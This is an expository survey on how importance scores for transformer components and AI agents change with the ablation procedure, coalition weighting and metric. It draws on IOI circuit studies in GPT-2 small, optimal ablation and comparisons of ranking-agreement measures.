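# Robustness of component importance scores to the removal procedure, the coalition distribution and the metric

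## What does a component's importance score measure?

An importance score is a number that describes how much one part of an AI system contributes to some measured behaviour of the whole. The part may be a small unit inside a neural network or a single agent in a team of AI agents. Researchers usually calculate the score by disabling the part, running the system again and recording how much the behaviour changes. They then rank the parts by score and use the ranking to decide which to study, edit or delete. But they can disable a part in several ways, leave the other parts running or disable some of them too, and measure the behaviour on several scales. A part that ranks near the top under one combination of these choices may rank much lower under another.

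### Transformers, circuits and one standard task

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP block reads from the stream, computes an output and adds it back. These internal values are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because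 outputs are added together, a component can influence any later one, not just those in the next layer. The effect of removing a component therefore depends on everything downstream of it.

A circuit is a small set of components or connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has already appeared, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the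 output.

IOI became a standard test case because the right answer is a single token, sentence templates can supply as many prompts as needed, and new results can be compared with a circuit already known in detail. Even before anyone removes a component, GPT-2 small's measured performance on IOI depends on the metric. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference (the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one) of 3.56. The model preferred the correct name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the task by accuracy on its own set of prompts, and reports 79.7% for the same model.

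### From a removal to a score

Let $N$ be the set of all components under study and $S$ any subset of it, called a coalition. Write $v(S)$ for the value of the chosen metric, averaged over a set of inputs, when the components in $S$ work normally and all the others output a replacement value. Then $v(N)$ is the performance of the intact model, and $v(\varnothing)$ is its performance with every component under study replaced. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is what component $i$ adds when exactly the components in $S$ are working alongside it. An importance score is a weighted average of such differences:

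$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights $w(S)$ are not negative and add up to 1.

All three of the researcher's choices appear in this formula. The replacement value, such as zero or the component's average activation, helps define $v$ because it fixes what the absent components output. The metric, such as logit difference or accuracy, also helps define $v$. The coalition distribution is $w$. Leave-one-out scoring puts all the weight on the coalition that contains every component except $i$, so $\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The Shapley and Banzhaf values each spread the weight differently over all coalitions. A setting is a choice of replacement value, coalition distribution and metric.

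A made-up example with two heads, A and B, and a single prompt illustrates each choice. Suppose the metric is the logit difference and absent heads output their average activation. The logit difference is 4 with both heads working, 3 with only A, 2 with only B, and 0 with neither.

- Leave-one-out gives A a score of 4 − 2 = 2 and B a score of 4 − 3 = 1.
- Suppose the researcher now replaces absent heads with zeros, and that zeroing B disturbs later layers so badly that the logit difference with only A working falls from 3 to 1. B's leave-one-out score rises to 3 and it overtakes A, although the model has not changed.
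- Go back to average activations and give equal weight to the coalition with the other head and the coalition without it. A now scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. With two components this change can alter the size of the scores but never their order; with three or more it can alter the order too.
- Finally, keep leave-one-out and average activations but measure accuracy, counting the model as correct whenever the logit difference is above zero. The model is correct with either head missing, so both heads score nothing.

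These choices matter in real models because a component's effect can depend on which other components are present. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in the IOI circuit that copy the correct name to the output only after an experimenter has knocked out the heads that normally do it. For such a head, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is small when $S$ includes the regular heads and larger when it does not, so the head has no single contribution until someone chooses how to weight the coalitions $S$.

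Sign conventions vary between papers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines importance as the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's loss. Higher loss is worse, so a useful component gets a positive score, as in the formula above. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) subtracts the metric on the normal run from the metric on the altered run, so a useful component gets a negative score if the metric is the logit difference.

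A high score also doesn't show that a component is specific to one behaviour, since removing it may damage many others. Li and Subramani built circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then disabled each task's own circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other tasks. Much of what ranked as important for one task also mattered for the other tasks. When components were scored with EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other circuits did on average. With RelP, another scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points.

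Running a large model once for every removal takes a lot of compute, so some methods, including EAP-IG and RelP, estimate the effects of all removals in a few passes. EAP-IG multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient (the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes). RelP replaces the gradient in this product with a relevance signal, which it passes back through the model layer by layer. Both methods estimate a removal score, so their results contain estimation error in addition to any effect of the setting.

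### Where the framework came from

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, where $v(S)$ is what the players in $S$ can earn together. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brought 26 existing methods for explaining a model's predictions under the same scheme. All of them work by removing input features, such as a patient's age or a patch of an image, and three choices determine each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses and how it summarises each feature's influence. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to produce more than 60 new methods, which suggests how many different measures of importance a single model can have. Their summary step is somewhat broader than a coalition distribution, since it also covers methods that select a set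 of features without scoring each one.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea inside a network, treating the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 as the players. They replaced a removed filter's output with its average over a set of validation images, and $v$ could be any performance measure, including accuracy or the disparity in results between demographic groups. They did not retrain the network after a removal, so the scores describe the network as already trained. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is good evidence that the top-ranked filters jointly matter for accuracy when removed filters are replaced by their averages, but it does not establish that another setting would have ranked the filters in the same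 order.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that research on input features, training data and internal components had been using the same techniques under different names. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, apply the three choices of removal procedure, coalition distribution and metric to teams of language-model agents, and state that a score depends on the query and is not a universal measure of importance. Game-theoretic scores do not always require removal. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes a Shapley-style credit for agents from one recorded run, without rerunning the team.

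### How to compare two rankings

Scores for the same components in two settings are often on different scales, such as a logit difference in one and a probability in the other, so subtracting one set from the other means little. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use feature-importance tools, 24 of whom thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The usual measures of agreement compare these same properties.

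Spearman correlation compares the two orderings as a whole. If $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ components without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

Top-$k$ overlap ignores everything below a cut-off. Its most common form is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both top-$k$ lists divided by the number in either. Krishna and colleagues divide by $k$ instead, which gives higher values. For example, two lists of ten that share five members have a Jaccard index of 0.33 but an overlap of 0.5 by their formula. Sign agreement is the share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists with the same sign, so a component that helps the behaviour in one list and hinders it in the other doesn't count. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores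 follow a straight line. Multiplying either set by a positive constant doesn't change it, but one component with a huge score in both settings can push it close to 1 regardless of the other scores.

These measures can disagree about the same pair of rankings. Here are invented scores for five heads:

| Head | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
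| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Heads 1 and 2 swap places and the others keep theirs, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, which most readers would call strong agreement. Pearson correlation is lower, at 0.78. The top-2 lists are identical, with a Jaccard index of 1, but the top-1 lists don't overlap, so their index is 0. Head 5 changes sign, so sign agreement over all five heads is 0.8. This result is good enough for a rough map of the important heads, but someone who plans to study or delete the single most important head would choose a different one in each setting.

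Spearman correlation is even less sensitive to changes at the top of longer lists. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If a change of setting completely reversed the order of the top ten and left the other 134 alone, $\rho$ would still be 0.999. But when most components have scores near zero, small errors reorder them and lower $\rho$, even if the few large scores never change. A correlation over all components therefore needs a top-$k$ measure beside it, with $k$ chosen to suit how the scores will be used.

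Li and Subramani compared two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same examples. The methods' component scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the circuits they selected for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG selected for two different tasks overlapped more, with a Jaccard index of 0.56. In these models, the choice of scoring method affected which components were selected more than the choice of task did.

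### Why two rankings differ

Two rankings can differ because their scores measure different things, because at least one ranking is a noisy estimate, or because the model or dataset changed. These causes call for different responses, and published comparisons do not always distinguish them.

Changing the replacement value, coalition distribution or metric changes what an importance score measures. Two rankings computed with different settings may therefore both be correct, each for its own setting, and more data will not make them agree. Méloux and colleagues describe one of their own experiments this way. They disabled components by feeding in activations from an input corrupted with random noise, and the selected circuit changed with the strength of the noise. Weak noise shows which components respond to a small disturbance, and there is no reason why the same components should respond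 to the large disturbance that strong noise causes.

Noise in the estimate is the variation in scores when the question stays fixed but the sample of inputs changes. Méloux and colleagues computed exact removal effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. An average over 100 such inputs has a standard error of about 5% of its value, so two connections whose true averages lie within a few percent of each other can easily swap ranks. The fast gradient estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. When the same team resampled its datasets with replacement and repeated the whole procedure, the resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.56 across three models and three tasks. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that the connections selected in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google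 model, overlapped between two draws of examples by 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. Two draws are few, but these figures are in line with the larger experiment.

Some of this noise comes from the scoring method and some from the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients and obtained circuits that overlapped at least as much as before when the data was resampled. A better estimator can therefore remove part of the instability, but not the variation between inputs that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects. A larger sample does make the average of those effects more precise.

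A changed dataset is harder to classify, because $v$ is an average over inputs and new inputs can involve new mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on different circuits for different sentence templates, even when a person would call the task the same. For subject–verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost nothing with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues reported a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 when they paraphrased their prompts. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the subject–verb task. Rankings also depend on the version of the model. Li and Subramani followed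 OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through training and found that the share of components recurring from one example to the next was highest early on and then declined.

Changing the removal procedure, the coalition distribution or the metric changes what an importance score measures, but judging robustness to these changes also requires knowing how much results vary between runs with the same settings. Suppose that two replacement values give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.56. If repeated runs with a single replacement value agree at 0.95, the replacement value has made a real difference, but if they agree only at 0.56, the comparison has detected nothing beyond sampling error. Similarly, when each setting's scores correlate at 0.8 with a rerun on fresh data, two settings with identical true scores would also correlate at about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.8 between them is no evidence that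 the settings disagree.

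## What can replace a removed component, and what does each replacement delete?

A researcher who disables a head must decide what it adds to the residual stream in place of its normal output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that a transformer has no null value for this purpose. Li and Subramani see no reason to expect the rest of the model to treat zero as neutral. A model could learn to do so through dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that dropout rewards a model for spreading each computation over many redundant components, which makes computations harder to locate.

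### The common replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal activation on input $x$, and let $\mathcal D$ be a dataset of inputs. $X'$ is an input drawn from $\mathcal D$ independently of $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is a prompt paired with $x$ that differs from it only in the information under study. $\mathbb E$ is an average.

| Removal procedure | Replacement value | What it deletes | What it leaves | What it needs |
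|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The whole activation, including its average | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb E[A(X')]$ | Variation between inputs | The average over $\mathcal D$ | A dataset |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | The link between the activation and the current input | The average and spread of the activations | A dataset and repeated draws |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share | Paired prompts |
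| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb E[A(\pi(X'))]$ | Variation between inputs | The average over the altered prompts | A set of altered prompts |
| Optimal | $a^*$, defined below | Variation between inputs | The constant that suits the rest of the model best | A dataset, a loss and optimisation |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x)+\varepsilon$ | Detail smaller than the noise | A blurred copy of the activation | A noise level |
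| Scaling down | $\alpha A(x)$, with $0<\alpha<1$ | Part of the signal's strength | The same signal, weaker | A factor $\alpha$ |

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb E_{X\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathcal L\bigl(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when the component's activation is fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal L$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

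Papers name these procedures inconsistently. Li and Subramani use "resample ablation" for activations taken from a paired prompt, which the table calls counterfactual ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. "Gaussian" can mean adding noise to an activation, which leaves some of the original in place. It can also mean replacing the activation with a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does, which is similar to resampling.

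### A mean needs a dataset

"Mean ablation" can refer to different procedures, depending on what the mean is taken over. Li and Janson average over 20,000 IOI prompts and keep a separate mean for each token position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses 96 IOI prompts and pools all the positions. Li and Subramani average over altered versions of the task's prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the pretraining distribution, which for the paper's small models is Python code in general.

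In mean ablation, the dataset used to compute the mean determines which parts of a component's contribution survive. For example, a head might raise the probability of every name whenever a name should come next. A name comes next in all IOI prompts, so the head writes nearly the same thing each time. The IOI mean therefore preserves almost all of its contribution, and its score is close to zero. A mean over general text would remove most of that contribution and lower the probability of the correct name. The score from the IOI mean reflects what the head does to distinguish one IOI prompt from another, while the score from the general-text mean also includes what it does to set up the task.

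Computing a separate mean for each token position can preserve information that the ablation is meant to remove. If only one prompt in the dataset has a twentieth token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Resampling needs the same care, since the researcher must specify which activations to draw from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests three versions of resample ablation on features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero on any given token. The first version draws from all of a feature's recorded values, including zeros. The second leaves zeros alone and replaces positive values only with other positive values. The third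 does the same but draws from similar token positions. With one type of autoencoder in GPT-2, the top 50 features under the first version were very different from those under the other two.

### Two heads that swap places

The choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two independent heads, P and Q. P has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is nearly constant. Q has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each head's score is the mean squared change in the output when that head is replaced and the other works normally.

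For a head with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing its activation with a constant $c$ gives

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(A-c)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2$$

Zero ablation sets $c=0$, so the score is the squared mean plus the variance. Mean ablation sets $c=\mu$, which leaves only the variance. Under resampling, the original and the replacement vary independently with the same variance, so their difference has twice that variance.

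| Replacement | Score | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ | 25.01 | 4 |
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 0.01 | 4 |
| Resample | $2\sigma^2$ | 0.02 | 8 |

P is about six times as important as Q under zero ablation, but Q is 400 times as important as P under mean ablation. Resampling doubles both mean-ablation scores, so Q still ranks above P.

If the mean comes from a different dataset, on which P averages 2 and Q still averages 0, P scores $0.01 + 3^2 = 9.01$ and again ranks above Q, even though both procedures are called mean ablation. Optimal ablation with squared error as its loss sets $c=\mu$, so it agrees with mean ablation on the original data. Scaling both heads by $\alpha$ multiplies their zero-ablation scores by $(1-\alpha)^2$, so P still ranks first. Adding noise of the same variance to each head gives them identical scores because the score then depends only on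 the noise.

Under counterfactual ablation, a head's score depends on how the prompts are paired. If the head's activation has the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the two activations in a pair have correlation $r$, the head scores $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which equals the resampling score when $r=0$. If the paired prompts share whatever Q responds to, $r$ is 1 and Q scores zero, however much its activation varies across the dataset.

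Both rankings are correct. P contributes more to the output, but Q carries nearly all the information about which input the model received. Which ranking is useful depends on the purpose. A researcher asking how the model tells inputs apart should study Q, so the mean-ablation score is the relevant one. That score is also the relevant one for an engineer who wants to shrink the model, because P's average output can be kept without keeping P. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that when the next step is a weighted sum, the engineer can add a removed unit's constant output to that step's bias and then delete the unit.

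### Why real models do not follow these rules

In the two-head model, a change of a given size has the same effect wherever it starts and whatever the other head's output is. Neither is true of transformers, because they are nonlinear. They rescale the residual stream before each block, so removing one large output changes the relative size of everything else in the stream. In the last step, which turns logits into probabilities, the same change in logits has a large effect when two answers are close and almost none when one is far ahead.

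The rule that resampling doubles the mean-ablation score fails in a simple case. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares that value, so the layer's output is always 1 when the head is intact. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its mean, 0, which changes the layer's output from 1 to 0, so the head scores 1. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, which leaves the layer's output at 1, so the head scores 0. Optimal ablation also gives 0, because the best constant is +1 or −1. The mean-ablation score here comes entirely from giving the next layer a value the head never produces.

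Asiaee works out how far the best constant lies from the mean in general, provided the change is small. Let $a_s$ be the activation on example $s$, $g_s$ the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and $h_s$ the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. The best constant is then approximately

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

as long as the curvatures add up to a positive number. This is an average that gives more weight to examples on which the loss is sensitive, with a correction for any overall slope. It equals the ordinary mean if the slope is zero on every example and the curvature is the same on all of them. It also equals the mean if the loss is the squared change in the logits and the logits depend linearly on the component, as the output does in the two-head model. Li and Janson make the same point about linearity and warn that in a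 strongly nonlinear model the mean can be an arbitrarily bad stand-in.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts several replacements on one scale. It records one component's activation on a true statement and on a false partner that differs only in the asserted attribute. The normal activation, from the true statement, is at +1, and the partner's activation is at −1. The midpoint, where the component favours neither answer, is at 0. Any value $v$ has the position $\lambda = 2(m-v)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint activation and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the normal one.

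Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. On the true statement, counterfactual ablation replaces 6 with 4, which gives −1. Replacing 6 with zero gives −5, far beyond the effect of the false statement. On the false statement, zero gives +5, which is five times the usual signal for "false". Zeroing this neuron therefore makes it signal "false" very strongly on both prompts instead of silencing it. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. Small and moderate replacements therefore had fairly predictable effects in these experiments, but −5 is outside the linear range.

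### What paired prompts leave in place

Counterfactual ablation avoids extreme values by replacing a component's activation with its activation on a nearly identical prompt. For IOI, Li and Janson replace the names in each prompt with random distinct ones, so that no name repeats and nothing indicates which is the answer. When the model must complete a year range such as "from 1889 to 18", they change the first year to one ending in 01, which makes every later completion equally valid. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the replacement preserves most of what the component encoded.

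Swapping activations between two prompts does not test how the model uses information the prompts share. Gao and colleagues give an example from a Python task in which the model must decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in how the code first defines the variable. The model has to copy the name to find the definition, but because the name is the same in both prompts, swapping activations doesn't disturb the copying. In the group's early experiments, circuits scored well on this kind of test even though they left out components that the task required.

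Suitable prompt pairs do not always exist. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city" with "Paris is not a city". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so replacing activations position by position puts the activation for "a" where the one for "city" should be. Reordered sentences and misspelled words cause the same problem. Ordinary resampling is even more prone to it, because two randomly chosen prompts may have nothing in common at any position.

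### Noise and partial removal

The best-known use of added noise is in a 2022 study of factual recall by Meng and colleagues. As Li and Janson describe it, the experiment adds noise to the vectors for the tokens that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the vectors' normal standard deviation. The experiment then restores one component at a time to its normal activation and measures how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns.

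Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, using an optimised constant instead of noise. The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the drop in probability with noise. With the constant, the maximum was 42.6%, from restoring layers 30 to 34. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was lower with the constant, at 1.7% compared with 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson call the results with the constant more precise. They do separate the layers more sharply, but that doesn't show they are more accurate, because nobody knows independently which layers of GPT-2-XL hold these facts.

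Scaling an activation down removes even less, because a later layer could in principle recover the original exactly by scaling it back up, unless $\alpha$ is zero. Li and Janson still use mixtures of the form $\alpha A(x) + (1-\alpha)a$ to search for circuits, because gradient descent can adjust a mixture gradually. They update the constant $a$ only on runs where $\alpha$ is zero, because the best value to blend with an activation differs from the best value to replace it.

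### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson sort all these procedures by whether the replacement depends on the current input. In a *total* ablation, the replacement is independent of the input, so the component no longer carries any information about it. Zero, mean, resample, counterfactual-mean and optimal ablation are total, as is replacement with a fresh Gaussian draw. In a *partial* ablation, such as counterfactual ablation, added noise or scaling, the replacement can depend on the input.

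A total ablation can hurt the model in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that later components needed, and *spoofing* gives them misleading information. With spoofing, the replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a combination that never arose in training.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and the classifier responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The component carried the same information in both cases, so all the extra loss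 is due to spoofing.

An importance score, they argue, should measure deletion alone. Since every total ablation deletes everything the component says about the input, any difference in loss between two of them must come from spoofing, and the one that does least damage contains the least of it. Optimal ablation is always that one. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the dataset when the component's activation is fixed at the constant $a$.
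2. A total ablation inserts some value $R$, possibly random, that is independent of the input. Its expected loss is therefore $\mathbb E[g(R)]$, an average of values of $g$.
3. By definition no value of $g$ is smaller than $g(a^*)$, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value it could include. So $\mathbb E[g(R)] \ge g(a^*)$.
4. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for the loss gap, which is the importance score.

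The second step fails for partial ablations, because a replacement that depends on the input can suit each input separately and do less damage than any constant. For example, scaling with $\alpha = 0.99$ will usually have almost no effect. The result also applies to the true minimum, which gradient descent only approximates.

### The comparison on IOI

To see how much spoofing matters in practice, Li and Janson scored all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI with six procedures. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference because they considered it the best earlier attempt to isolate the effect of deletion.

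| Procedure | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Average loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, optimal ablation caused about a ninth of the damage that zero ablation did and a third of the damage that mean ablation did. By Li and Janson's definitions, the extra damage from the older methods is spoofing, which would then account for most of what the older total methods measure. Zero ablation also ranks the components least like the reference. The other three older methods agree with the reference about equally well, and the differences between their scores (0.825, 0.828 and 0.833) are too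 small to draw conclusions from.

The last column shows a limit to the agreement between optimal and counterfactual ablation. Their gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but on average the optimal gap is only 12% of the counterfactual one, so a minority of components must have much larger scores under counterfactual ablation. Researchers are most likely to care about these components, yet a disagreement about their order would barely lower the rank correlation.

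KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so in a linear model resampling would cause about twice as much loss as mean ablation. The median shares imply a ratio of about 1.9 for a typical component, but the averages give 1.4. The linear rule seems to break down for components with large effects, which dominate the averages.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, deliberately introduces the disturbance that optimal ablation is designed to avoid. It tests an explanation of a model by resampling whatever should not matter if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two conditions. If two activations have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them should not affect performance. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, any value it takes in the training data should work as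 a replacement.

Mean ablation is a weaker test than the second condition because it tries only one replacement value, while causal scrubbing tries the whole range. Gao and colleagues found the full condition much harder to satisfy and used means instead. Chan and colleagues had objected that means can push a model into states it never normally enters, distort the measured performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should harm performance much more often than they help it, so such states are unlikely to be the reason a circuit passes under mean ablation.

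That reply is reasonable for means but does not apply to every replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had identified as important and replaced all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled activations. Much of what a model's components write lowers the logit of the token the model eventually predicts, so zeroing the rest of the model can raise that logit above its normal level.

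### Is optimal ablation the right default?

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as "in a certain sense" the canonical choice, but that sense is narrow. Their theorem singles out this method given the question of how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. Even then, the answer depends on several further choices.

Optimal ablation scores depend partly on the loss used to fit the replacement constants. Li and Janson measure the distance from the intact model's output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopts optimal ablation but uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data. A constant fitted to the correct answers may make the ablated model better at the task than the intact one, which can give the component a negative score. Li and Janson's loss cannot produce negative scores, because the intact model's distance from itself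 is zero and no distance can be smaller.

Whether the constant varies by token position also matters. Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each position when they score single components, but one constant for all positions when they evaluate circuits. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are missing, so $v(S)$ requires a new optimisation for every coalition $S$. Li and Janson say that their method can be combined with Shapley values, which is true in principle, but they found it impractical to refit the constants for every candidate circuit during a search.

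A more basic objection is that researchers do not always want to measure least damage. They may instead want to know what the component would have done if one fact in the prompt had been different, which counterfactual ablation tests, or how much each head in the two-head model adds to the output in total, which zero ablation measures. A constant chosen to help the rest of the model may also overstate how well the rest of the model works without the component. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimisation might activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many such spare mechanisms for a complex task. They also accept that some spoofing can remain, since a component whose output always carries definite information may have no value that means "unknown".

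Zhang and colleagues found that optimal constants, which minimise the average loss, can fail to reproduce the full model's errors. They kept the 26 heads of the original IOI circuit, replaced the other heads, and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. With optimal constants, it agreed on virtually every prompt that GPT-2 small answers correctly, but on only 10.0% of those it gets wrong. Mean ablation reproduced 15.2% of the errors and counterfactual ablation 40.6%, although the latter also lowered agreement on the correct prompts to 91.2%. GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, so reproducing them does little to reduce the average loss. On a Python task where the model is wrong about a third of the time, optimal constants reproduced more of the errors than the other two methods for the hand-built circuit, but fewer for some circuits found automatically.

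Optimal ablation therefore suits researchers who want to know how much a task depends on the information a component carries, and who can specify the dataset, the loss and the form of the constant. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is the correct one.

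## How often does a different replacement value change the ranking?

Li and Janson's comparison of replacement values on IOI covers one task in one small model. Four comparisons from 2026 cover other tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters, but they are too few and too different to show how often reversals occur. In two, the main result held under a new replacement value, although effect sizes changed. In the other two, a result that looked secure with one replacement value disappeared with another.

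### A head that matters only under zero ablation

The clearest reversal comes from a small test on Gemma-2-2B in May 2026. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 12 and looked for a feature involved in induction, where a model that has read "A B" predicts "B" when it meets "A" again. The researcher scored each feature by how much more strongly it fired on 2,000 such sequences than on matched controls, and chose the highest-scoring one. The researcher then disabled the heads of layer 12 one at a time to see which ones made it fire. The means used as replacement values came from the same 2,000 sequences.

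| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the feature's main source. Under mean ablation, none of the four heads lowers the feature when removed, and the largest change comes from head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation. The Spearman correlation between the two methods is 0.2 when the heads are ranked by how much removing them lowers the feature, and −0.2 when they are ranked by the size of the change in either direction. Neither correlation suggests that the methods agree, though four heads are too few to conclude much from either.

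Disabling head 6 reduced another feature in the same autoencoder, one that responds to repeated phrasing, by about 30% under both procedures. Switching between the same two replacement values in the same layer therefore reversed the result for one feature but not for the other.

The experiment covered one layer of one model, used artificial sequences and a single autoencoder size, and did not include resample ablation. The qualitative result recurred when the researcher retrained the autoencoder with other random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run.

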